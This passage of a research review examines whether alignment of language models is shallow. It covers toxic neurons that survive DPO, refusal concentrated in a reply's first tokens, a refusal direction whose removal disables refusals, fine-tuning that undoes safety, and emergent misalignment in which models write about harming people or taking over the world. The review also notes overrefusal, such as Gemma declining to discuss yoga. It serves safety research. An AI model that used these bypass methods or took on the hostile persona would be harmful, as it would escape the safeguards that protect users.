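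The explanation from the GPT-2 study covers only the top row. Changing just the neurons in that row achieved 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but 2% to 7% in the larger models.

Any neuron that reduces toxicity has to fall into one of these four groups, because its value vector points one way or the other and its activation is either positive or negative. The groups are therefore not four separate mechanisms. If half of a model's vectors pointed each way and half of its activations were negative, each group would contain about a quarter of the neurons by chance, which is close to what the larger models show. Changing all four groups lowered toxicity further than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, but this is unsurprising because the change left out every neuron that DPO had made more toxic. The important finding is that the effect is spread across so many neurons, about 239,000 in Llama.

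The analysis also depends on a single probe direction taken from the last layer. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one direction and increased it along another. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained separate probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A last-layer probe can measure a neuron's direct contribution to the final residual stream, but it may miss contributions that pass through later layers first.

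Yang, Sondej and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities from pretraining are "merely thinly masked", and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back, but their results do not establish this. A reduction in toxicity spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could also be robust, because disturbing a few of them would restore little toxicity. The reversal in GPT-2 suggests that its detoxification was fragile, but a few toxic neurons also mattered more in GPT-2 than in the other models.

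### From surviving vectors to a surviving style

All four models kept their value vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors before and after DPO. This is much weaker evidence than it seems that the offensive style was never removed. For GPT-2, there is good support for the claim that the machinery behind toxic language survives alignment, since the researchers found components that promote toxic words, showed that they affect the output, found them again after alignment and brought the toxicity back.

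DPO left nearly every vector in the model in place, not just the toxic ones. By the same test, any other behaviour would also count as having survived, even one that training had changed completely. If DPO had taught GPT-2 to write about gardening in response to hostile prompts, the old vectors would presumably still have survived. The toxic vectors' survival would be more informative if training had substantially changed other components.

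A value vector that promotes swear words is only part of an abusive style. The same vector would be useful for continuing an insult, quoting one or writing dialogue for a film. The style also depends on when the model uses those words and whom it directs them at. These in turn depend on the key vectors and on everything that earlier layers add to the residual stream. DPO changed those inputs, and whether this counts as removing the style depends on how easily they change back.

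The reversal shows that someone who understands GPT-2's internals can make the old components work again, but not that ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. Lee and colleagues present their findings as an explanation of why a hundred fine-tuning examples can undo alignment. This is plausible, because only a few more tiny changes might be needed to cancel a shift made up of many tiny changes. However, neither they nor Yang, Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned a detoxified model to check. A direct test would be to fine-tune one on harmless data such as Dolly and measure whether the toxic neurons become active again as toxicity rises.

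Nor does the reversal support the distribution claim, because a toxicity score can return to its old level without the same insults coming back.

The findings from larger models don't refute the claim that the toxic machinery survives, but they make it harder to test. The small percentages measure the share of DPO's effect that came from making toxic neurons less active, not the share of the original toxicity that came from those neurons. A base model's toxicity could depend heavily on these neurons even if DPO counteracts them mostly by other means. But if toxicity in larger models is spread as widely as its reduction, there may be no small set of toxic parts to check for after DPO.

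Attempts to remove toxicity from inside the model have met the same difficulty. Atil and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters so that their internal activity on toxic text no longer pointed in the toxic direction at any of nine layers. This lowered toxicity by 6% to 24%. A method designed to remove dangerous knowledge, which targets internal activity more crudely, lowered it by only 2% to 3%. In Llama's toxicity probe, many dimensions had substantial weights and none dominated, which the researchers take to mean that changing single neurons would not be enough. DPO roughly halved toxicity in similar models, though a different classifier measured it. Avoiding toxic output therefore seems much easier than removing its internal basis.

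### Whether small weight changes are superficial

Training that gives a model useful new abilities can also leave most of its weights unchanged, so tiny weight changes alone don't show that detoxification is superficial, although people often treat them as evidence that it is. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

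| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 86.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reinforcement learning for mathematics | 68.5% |

The number of weights that training changes is a poor guide to how deep the change is. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, and it became much better at reasoning. Some of that ability may have come from pretraining, but few people would call the change cosmetic. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on example answers left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, even though the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that it mostly teaches format.

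The number of weights DPO changes seems to depend more on how familiar the training data is. DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning on similar text, so the model already gives the DPO examples a fairly high probability and needs few adjustments. When Mukherjee and colleagues studied DPO on unfamiliar data, less than 8% of the weights stayed the same.

Rounding also explains some of the apparent stability. Developers usually store weights in a compact number format, and *The Path Not Taken* (2025) notes that a stored weight changes only if the update is larger than about half the gap to the next number the format can represent. According to the paper, rounding makes reinforcement learning appear to change fewer weights than it does, but doesn't cause the underlying tendency to change some weights rather than others.

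Lee and colleagues had suggested instead that the changes are small because DPO penalizes the model for straying from the reference model. In an experiment with another reinforcement learning method, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% of weights stayed the same with such a penalty and 68.8% without it. This counts against the suggestion, though the experiment measured how many weights changed, not how far they moved.

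The overall structure of the weights is also weak evidence that detoxification is superficial. A weight matrix $W$ can be written as $U \Sigma V^{T}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of the connections between them. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) report that instruction tuning multiplies nearly all the strengths by a common factor and rotates the two sets of directions together. They found almost the same pattern in models that had learned long chains of reasoning from a stronger model. The strengths in two models with different pretraining data were not related by a common factor. Training after pretraining seems to preserve the base model's structure whatever it teaches, so we learn little about toxicity in particular from finding that structure intact in a detoxified model.

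### Recognising abuse and writing it

Even a well-aligned model has to recognise abuse. If it needs the same components to recognise abuse and to write it, good alignment should leave those components in place, and finding them there would not mean that alignment had failed.

The GPT-2 study suggests that the abilities to recognise and to write toxic text overlap. Lee and colleagues trained their probe only to recognise toxic comments, yet subtracting its direction made the model's output less toxic. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes a detoxification method that relies on the same overlap. The method ranks every neuron by how well its activity alone identifies toxic sentences in the input, then intervenes on the best detectors to reduce toxic output. Neither result shows that the overlap is complete, because other components could handle only one of the two tasks.

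The best evidence that the abilities can be separated concerns harmful answers rather than rude ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* scored each weight in aligned Llama and Qwen models by how much it contributed to harmful answers, then removed those that mattered for such answers but not for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the models could not refuse. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also affected hate speech. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

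An aligned model can lose much of its ability to produce harmful content and still understand it. The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain why they were harmful, though they often refused at first, and the researchers had to prevent these refusals to see that the abilities were intact. Harmful generation was also separate from refusal, since the models could still give harmful answers after the researchers removed weights involved in refusal.

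The removed weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights produces nothing coherent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the answers, which suggests the underlying knowledge had survived. Whether the same is true of tone remains open. An insult uses ordinary words and needs no special knowledge, so the components for recognising and writing insults may overlap more than those for recognising and writing malware.

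Alignment may also help explain the difference between the studies. The GPT-2 probe came from a base model, and the weights behind harmful answers were much easier to separate in aligned models than in base models.

### Longer post-training

Current assistants go through far more training, of several kinds, than the models in the two DPO studies. Yang, Sondej and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons after other kinds of training, but did not test this.

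Some researchers think preference training in general works in a similarly simple way. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO steers a model's internal activity along a small number of directions and does not rewrite what the model believes. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) found that the effect of instruction tuning in Llama-3.2-1B was concentrated in one middle layer, and that four directions reproduced nearly all of it. That experiment used one pair of models and 80 examples, so it is weak evidence against the wide spread that Yang, Sondej and colleagues found. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes from DPO in Tulu 3 8B spanned almost every possible direction. This can be consistent with simple steering, because a complicated change to the weights can still shift a model's activity in a simple way on a particular kind of prompt.

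Comparisons of base models with fully trained assistants show a mixture of old and new mechanisms. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped where versions of Llama-3.1-8B process simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The base model's maps correlated with those of the later versions at 0.98 to 0.998. Copying internal activity from the base model into the trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that training kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was also similar before and after post-training, but the direction associated with refusal had changed. If offensive style behaves like factual knowledge, it probably survives long post-training, but it might behave more like refusal.

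*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* offers the clearest sign that longer training can reorganise a model internally. The study compared successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, removing weights reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more, and the reduction largely disappeared when the model could not refuse. From the DPO stage onwards, removing weights impaired the model's ability to give harmful answers while damaging its general knowledge much less. Instruction tuning alone did not produce this separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. The paper attributes the change to alignment, but acknowledges that a controlled experiment would be needed to rule out the effect of additional training in general.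 The study measured compliance with harmful requests, so toxic neurons in the same checkpoints may have changed differently.

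## Where refusal and offensive personas are represented

Detoxification left GPT-2's toxic value vectors in place but changed what activates them. In assistants that also refuse requests, researchers have traced much of the control over refusal to the first words of a reply and to a few directions in the model's internal activity. They have also found an internal feature that represents a toxic character, and training on a narrow, flawed task can activate it.

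### The first words of a reply

An aligned model and its base model differ most in how they begin to answer a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and compared the two models' predictions at every position in the answer. For a request $x$ and the part of the answer already written, $y_{<k}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions is

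$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. It is zero when the models agree. If the aligned model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and the base model 5% of the time, and all other openings count as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.65.

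The paper plots the divergences but doesn't list their values. In both model families, the curve is far higher over the first few tokens than later. This pattern alone is weak evidence. The start of an answer makes the rest easier to predict, so any two competent models should agree more as the answer goes on.

Supplying the first words of the reply is a better test. The aligned Llama began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful compliance rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. When the aligned Llama was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued the answer 42.1% of the time.

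The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If alignment cuts the probability of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.0005, the whole harmful answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the probability of continuing after that opening stays the same as in the base model. Ordinary training puts little pressure on this second probability. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which rarely begin harmfully once it has learned to refuse.

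This is good evidence that alignment is shallow for refusals. The base models could already continue an apology, so alignment mainly had to make the apology likely. Tone may work differently, because an insult can come at any point in a reply and no fixed opening could prevent it. The standard toxicity test scores continuations of at most 20 tokens, so it can't show how far into a reply detoxification reaches.

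Refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, which also helps explain why fine-tuning undoes it so quickly. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions changed most for those tokens. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data produced a similar pattern. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised harmful compliance to 22.1%, and more than 600 raised it only to 25.5%. The researchers suggest that the aligned model was very confident in stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries began without preamble. Correcting this took large updates, which may have also disturbed how the model begins refusals. In a separate comparison, starting the training more gently cut harmful compliance after training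 on the summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, which supports this explanation. The gentler start made no difference with harmful examples.

### Training for deeper effects

Qi, Panda and colleagues then trained the aligned Llama to recover after starting a harmful answer. They trained it to refuse 256 harmful requests, sometimes from the beginning of the reply and sometimes after part of a harmful answer. They also trained it on its own answers to ordinary instructions to keep it useful. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. The table shows harmful compliance rates.

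| Test | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned on school mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The deeper model was only slightly less useful than the original. It won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while the original won 51.8%. Part of the benefit could come from the additional safety training itself, since about half of that training consisted of ordinary refusals.

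Deeper training protected the model well against harmless data but much less well against harmful examples. Shallowness in this sense therefore only partly explains why a hundred harmful examples are enough to undo refusals. These examples train the model to produce every token of a harmful answer, so they can undo a late refusal as well as an early one.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the starting model unchanged and penalised changes to its predictions during fine-tuning, most heavily for the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama complied with 4.6% of harmful requests instead of 88.9%, and Gemma with 1.9% instead of 81.6%. A weak penalty on all tokens only reduced Llama's compliance to 86.2%. A strong one reduced it to 0.5%, but the model then learned ordinary tasks less well. The loss was modest for database queries but severe for school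 mathematics, where it solved 2.1% of problems instead of 41.7%. Harmful fine-tuning apparently has to change the opening words of responses to work well, at least in these two models.

The training method also affects how far into a reply alignment reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly (an average score of 9.0 versus 3.3 across three models). Standard DPO also suppressed this text somewhat, so even ordinary alignment affects more than the first few words.

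A model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless text after the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured this activity at different points in harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. It reports that harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart at these markers as the answer grew longer, while activity on the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. Evidently, a model's internal activity can reflect that an answer is harmful while the model continues to write it. This ability may not depend much on alignment, since models without any safety training can also learn to tell toxic text from harmless text.

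### A direction for refusal

Each state of a model's residual stream is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in this space that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and controlled refusal. When they removed activity along this direction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%. Adding activity along it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

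General abilities were mostly unaffected. Scores on standard benchmarks, excluding a test of truthfulness, fell by less than one percentage point on average. The altered Llama also answered harmless instructions in almost the same words as before. That sample was small and toxicity was not measured, but the result suggests that a model can stop refusing without becoming rude.

The refusal direction seems to exist before alignment. In four pairs of models, the base model's activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues conclude that safety training reuses an existing representation. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since alignment may have added only the connection between that representation and a refusal. Du and colleagues found that post-training changed the direction associated with refusal,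 which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless the part that survives represents harm rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues leave that possibility open and say it is unclear what the direction represents.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 243 harmful examples, which removed refusals just as thoroughly. But they compared only the resulting behaviour and ordinary prediction error, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning on a few harmful examples works by weakening this direction.

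### More than one direction

Later studies found that a single direction can control refusal, but other directions can too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for groups of directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. A cone is a set of basic directions and all their positive mixtures, and moving along any of them changes refusal. Finding one effective direction therefore doesn't show that a model has only one mechanism for refusal.

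Refusals also differ by subject. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing unsafe requests, lacking an ability and needing more information. The directions were distinct, though those concerning safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind, including unnecessary ones. The paper explains this by saying that all refusals share a core of internal features, while each category has further features that shape how the model words its refusal. The decision to refuse is therefore partly separate from the wording.

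Models may also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Zhao and others (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, from different positions in the prompt. Changing one did not simply change the other, and some attacks suppressed refusal but left the model's internal representation of harmfulness intact.

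These results show that refusal is easy to switch off, but a model must still learn which requests to decline and how to switch between answering and refusing. Disabling the switch leaves the rest of that learning in place. When Arditi and colleagues asked the altered Llama which requests in a list it should reject, it picked the same ones as the original model, though its reasons were muddled. In Llama-2-7B, the altered model's harmful compliance was 79.9% without Meta's standing safety instructions and 22.6% with them, so some ability to refuse had survived. The Qwen models showed no such effect.

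Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*. They write that finding the components of refusal in these experiments supports the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". They also warn that the locations and effects found in one model may not carry over to another, and apply the same caution to the few-tokens result. A study of refusal can miss behaviour such as politeness, which can appear in replies where the question of refusing never arises.

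### Hostility from a narrow flaw

Fine-tuning can also change a model's apparent character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes responded to unrelated questions by writing that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

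Misaligned replies made up 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected for their interesting answers, and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes, so the model must have learned from the context as well as the code.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest aligned models, became reliably more misaligned in both training runs. One of the unfinished sentences was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the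 person down with a gun.

Misalignment also came late in training. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they were still as aligned as the secure-code versions. Even DeepSeek-V3.1, which changed earliest, had trained on about a thousand examples by then. That is far more than the hundred harmful examples that can remove refusals, so emergent misalignment is poor evidence that a handful of examples can bring back an offensive style.

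In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) scored replies to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned replies.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

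Secure code lowered the scores of both Qwen models too, so some of their decline came from fine-tuning as such.

### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traced emergent misalignment to features inside GPT-4o. The OpenAI researchers began by showing that training data other than insecure code could also cause it. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 pieces of incorrect advice in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

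To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. From its 2.1 million features, they selected those that became more active after the bad training, then tested whether strengthening or weakening each one changed the model's behaviour. Ten features had the strongest effects.

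The most influential feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in web text, and the researchers call it the *toxic persona* feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In the main comparison, how much the feature's activity changed perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in tests. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

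This is evidence that the mechanisms behind offensive output survive alignment in a commercial assistant as well as in GPT-2. OpenAI had given GPT-4o extensive post-training, yet the feature could still drive its replies. Like GPT-2's toxic vectors, the feature has legitimate uses, such as writing a villain's dialogue. The tests counted malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, not insults, so they show more clearly that a hostile character returns than that abusive language does.

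A small amount of good data reversed the change. In the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure answers, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned replies to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The paper's summary table gives 200 examples for full suppression. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced misaligned replies to 0.5%. A single safety example can similarly restore refusals. Since changes in either direction can be this quick, their speed doesn't show which behaviour is deeper.

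The reversal was also incomplete, since some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level on a wider set of tests after further training. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated health examples had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects but had done less to reduce the insecure coding itself.

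### The base model or a new character

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes alignment and returns the model to its base behaviour. He compared the base, aligned and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a reply in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous people. The base and misaligned models gave the words in this reply similar probabilities, while the aligned model gave them much lower ones. After "I wish I could", the aligned model strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions across more words, including "control" and "erase".

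This is close to the right test of whether the base model's own style comes back, because it compares the probabilities of particular words. Giordani reports that the pattern holds across datasets, but the detailed comparison covers only one reply, and two models can look alike because both make less certain predictions, even if they don't share a style. He also found that the insecure and educational versions of the code push the model's weights in opposing directions. This finding is weaker than it sounds because he subtracted an average before comparing the gradients. If that average covered both datasets, their gradients would tend to point in opposite directions whatever the datasets contained.

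Models with little or no alignment to lose can also become misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no safety training. Fine-tuning on bad advice affected it about as much as the ordinary version. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 became significantly more misaligned in one of two runs. Erosion of safety training can't explain these cases. They fit better with the idea that bad examples make the model more likely to act as a villainous character, because such a character would plausibly give bad advice.

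Schreiber and Goldstein find that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, which they take as a sign of erosion. But a model that starts with a high score can also drop by more.

Fine-tuning on insecure code may do more than switch the model's default character. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Across the four models, answers also became less consistent when the same character was asked the same question again, by an average of 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. Making the default assistant a villain would not by itself make the other characters' answers more extreme or less consistent, so insecure code seems to have also damaged the model's ability to tell characters apart.

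## Models pretrained on filtered or rewritten text

Changing the pretraining text is the strongest available test of whether an offensive style returns because the model learned it in pretraining. Researchers can pretrain models on text that differs only in how much abusive or harmful material it contains, then give them all the same alignment training and fine-tune them on the same examples. If the style returns only because of what the models learned in pretraining, fine-tuning should bring it back less readily in models pretrained on little of that material. Inspecting a network can show that the components behind the style survive alignment, as GPT-2's toxic vectors survived DPO, but not that they cause the style to return.

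When a model pretrained on filtered text produces toxic language after fine-tuning, the cause is harder to identify. The model may have learned the behaviour during fine-tuning, pieced it together from harmless text, or picked it up from passages the filter missed. Pretraining is also expensive, so these experiments use models of at most 7 billion parameters, often with a single pretraining run for each version of the text.

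### Adding toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text filtered at several toxicity thresholds. Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying toxicity. The strictest filter kept 61% of the text and lowered question-answering performance by an average of 2.7%, perhaps partly because the model was trained on less text.

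If a model needs to recognise abuse in order to avoid it, some toxic pretraining text might make alignment easier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. They reasoned that a network represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. They defined the *entanglement* of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept,

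$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or points exactly the opposite way. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, where $N$ is larger than $M$, the most entangled concept must have

$$E \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

The researchers trained a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. Measured entanglement was around 0.8 for common concepts and higher for a concept that was rare in the training data. The rare concept's entanglement fell as it became more common. By analogy, a model trained on very little abusive text may represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for harmless concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage those too.

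The researchers then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version's training data included the same 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web text. The researchers added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained on each mixture twice.

The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 20%, but they also became better at detecting toxicity. The researchers trained linear probes on each attention head, a unit that brings in information from earlier tokens. With 25% 4chan text, the probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic in the model trained on 4chan text, compared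 with 6 in the model trained only on C4.

The higher-accuracy heads matter because the study's main detoxification method, *steering*, shifts the activity of the 30 best heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the model pretrained on clean text with the one whose pretraining text was 10% 4chan. The scores are from Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the web prompts are from Gehman and colleagues' collection.

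| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Web prompts, clean text | Web prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
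| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model pretrained with 4chan data was initially more toxic than the clean-text model, but it was less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering made it worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean-text model. Weak steering of the 4chan model is a fairer comparison because it raised the loss only to 2.65. On ToxiGen, the weakly steered 4chan model was still less toxic than the strongly steered clean-text model. On the web prompts, it was about as toxic as the clean-text model with medium steering, which had a loss of 2.72.

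Steering helped most when around 10% of the pretraining text came from 4chan, and helped less as that share grew. Li, Chen and colleagues also tried an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean-text model and 38.5% against the model trained with 4chan text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against both.

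These results show that pretraining on abusive text can make a model easier to control, but not that the control lasts. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can turn it off and get the more toxic base model back. DPO does change the weights, but the researchers did not fine-tune the models afterwards to see whether its effect persisted.

The advantage of the 4chan model could disappear under later fine-tuning, because it has further to relapse. Suppose that both models lose the same share $s$ of the reduction that DPO achieved. On the web prompts, their scores would then be

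$$T_{\text{4chan}} = 13.0 + 33.1\,s, \qquad T_{\text{clean}} = 29.7 + 1.5\,s$$

These are equal when $s$ is about 0.53, so the 4chan model would be more toxic if fine-tuning undid more than about half of the reduction. In Hawkins and colleagues' study, harmless data undid 90% of the reduction in Gemma-2-2B and none of it in Llama-2, so either model could end up more toxic.

### Rewriting harmful text

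Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, fine-tuned their models after alignment. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then pretrained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on the raw mixture and another on only the documents that scored 0. For the other models, they added replacements for the harmful documents. A language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 to explain their context and risks. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Documents scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker declines a harmful request, and then essays explaining why such requests are wrong, which the researchers call moral education.

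All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and afterward they almost never complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw mixture | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
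| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The second row is the closest the study comes to a direct test of the storage explanation, and the result counts against it. The model that had read only the safest documents relapsed most, but it should have relapsed least if models relapse because pretraining taught them to be harmful. Maini and colleagues suggest that this model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any.

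The five-point difference from the raw mixture may be noise, since Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move a fine-tuned model's compliance by nine points. But even if the two rates are equal, filtering gave no protection.

The raw mixture also had much less abuse in it than an ordinary web collection. It consisted of programming questions, mathematics, synthetic textbooks and web pages selected for educational value. The experiment therefore compared a model trained on little harmful text with one trained on even less. A larger contrast, like the one between C4 and 4chan, might have given a different result.

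The improvements in the last two rows came from adding text that teaches refusal and the reasons for it. This is safety training done earlier and on a much larger scale, and the rewritten documents alone make up a synthetic collection of about 100 billion tokens. The results are good evidence that safety lessons last longer when a model learns them in pretraining, but they do little to show that leaving out harmful text makes a model safe.

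Before instruction tuning, the model pretrained with the safety data completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for the standard model. Instruction tuning brought both rates close to zero, so a test of the aligned models would not have shown the difference, but it reappeared after fine-tuning on mathematics.

### Warning tags and timing

Maini and colleagues also tried marking harmful text instead of removing it. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages so that the model learned to predict the tag in such text. When the model generates text, a modified search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

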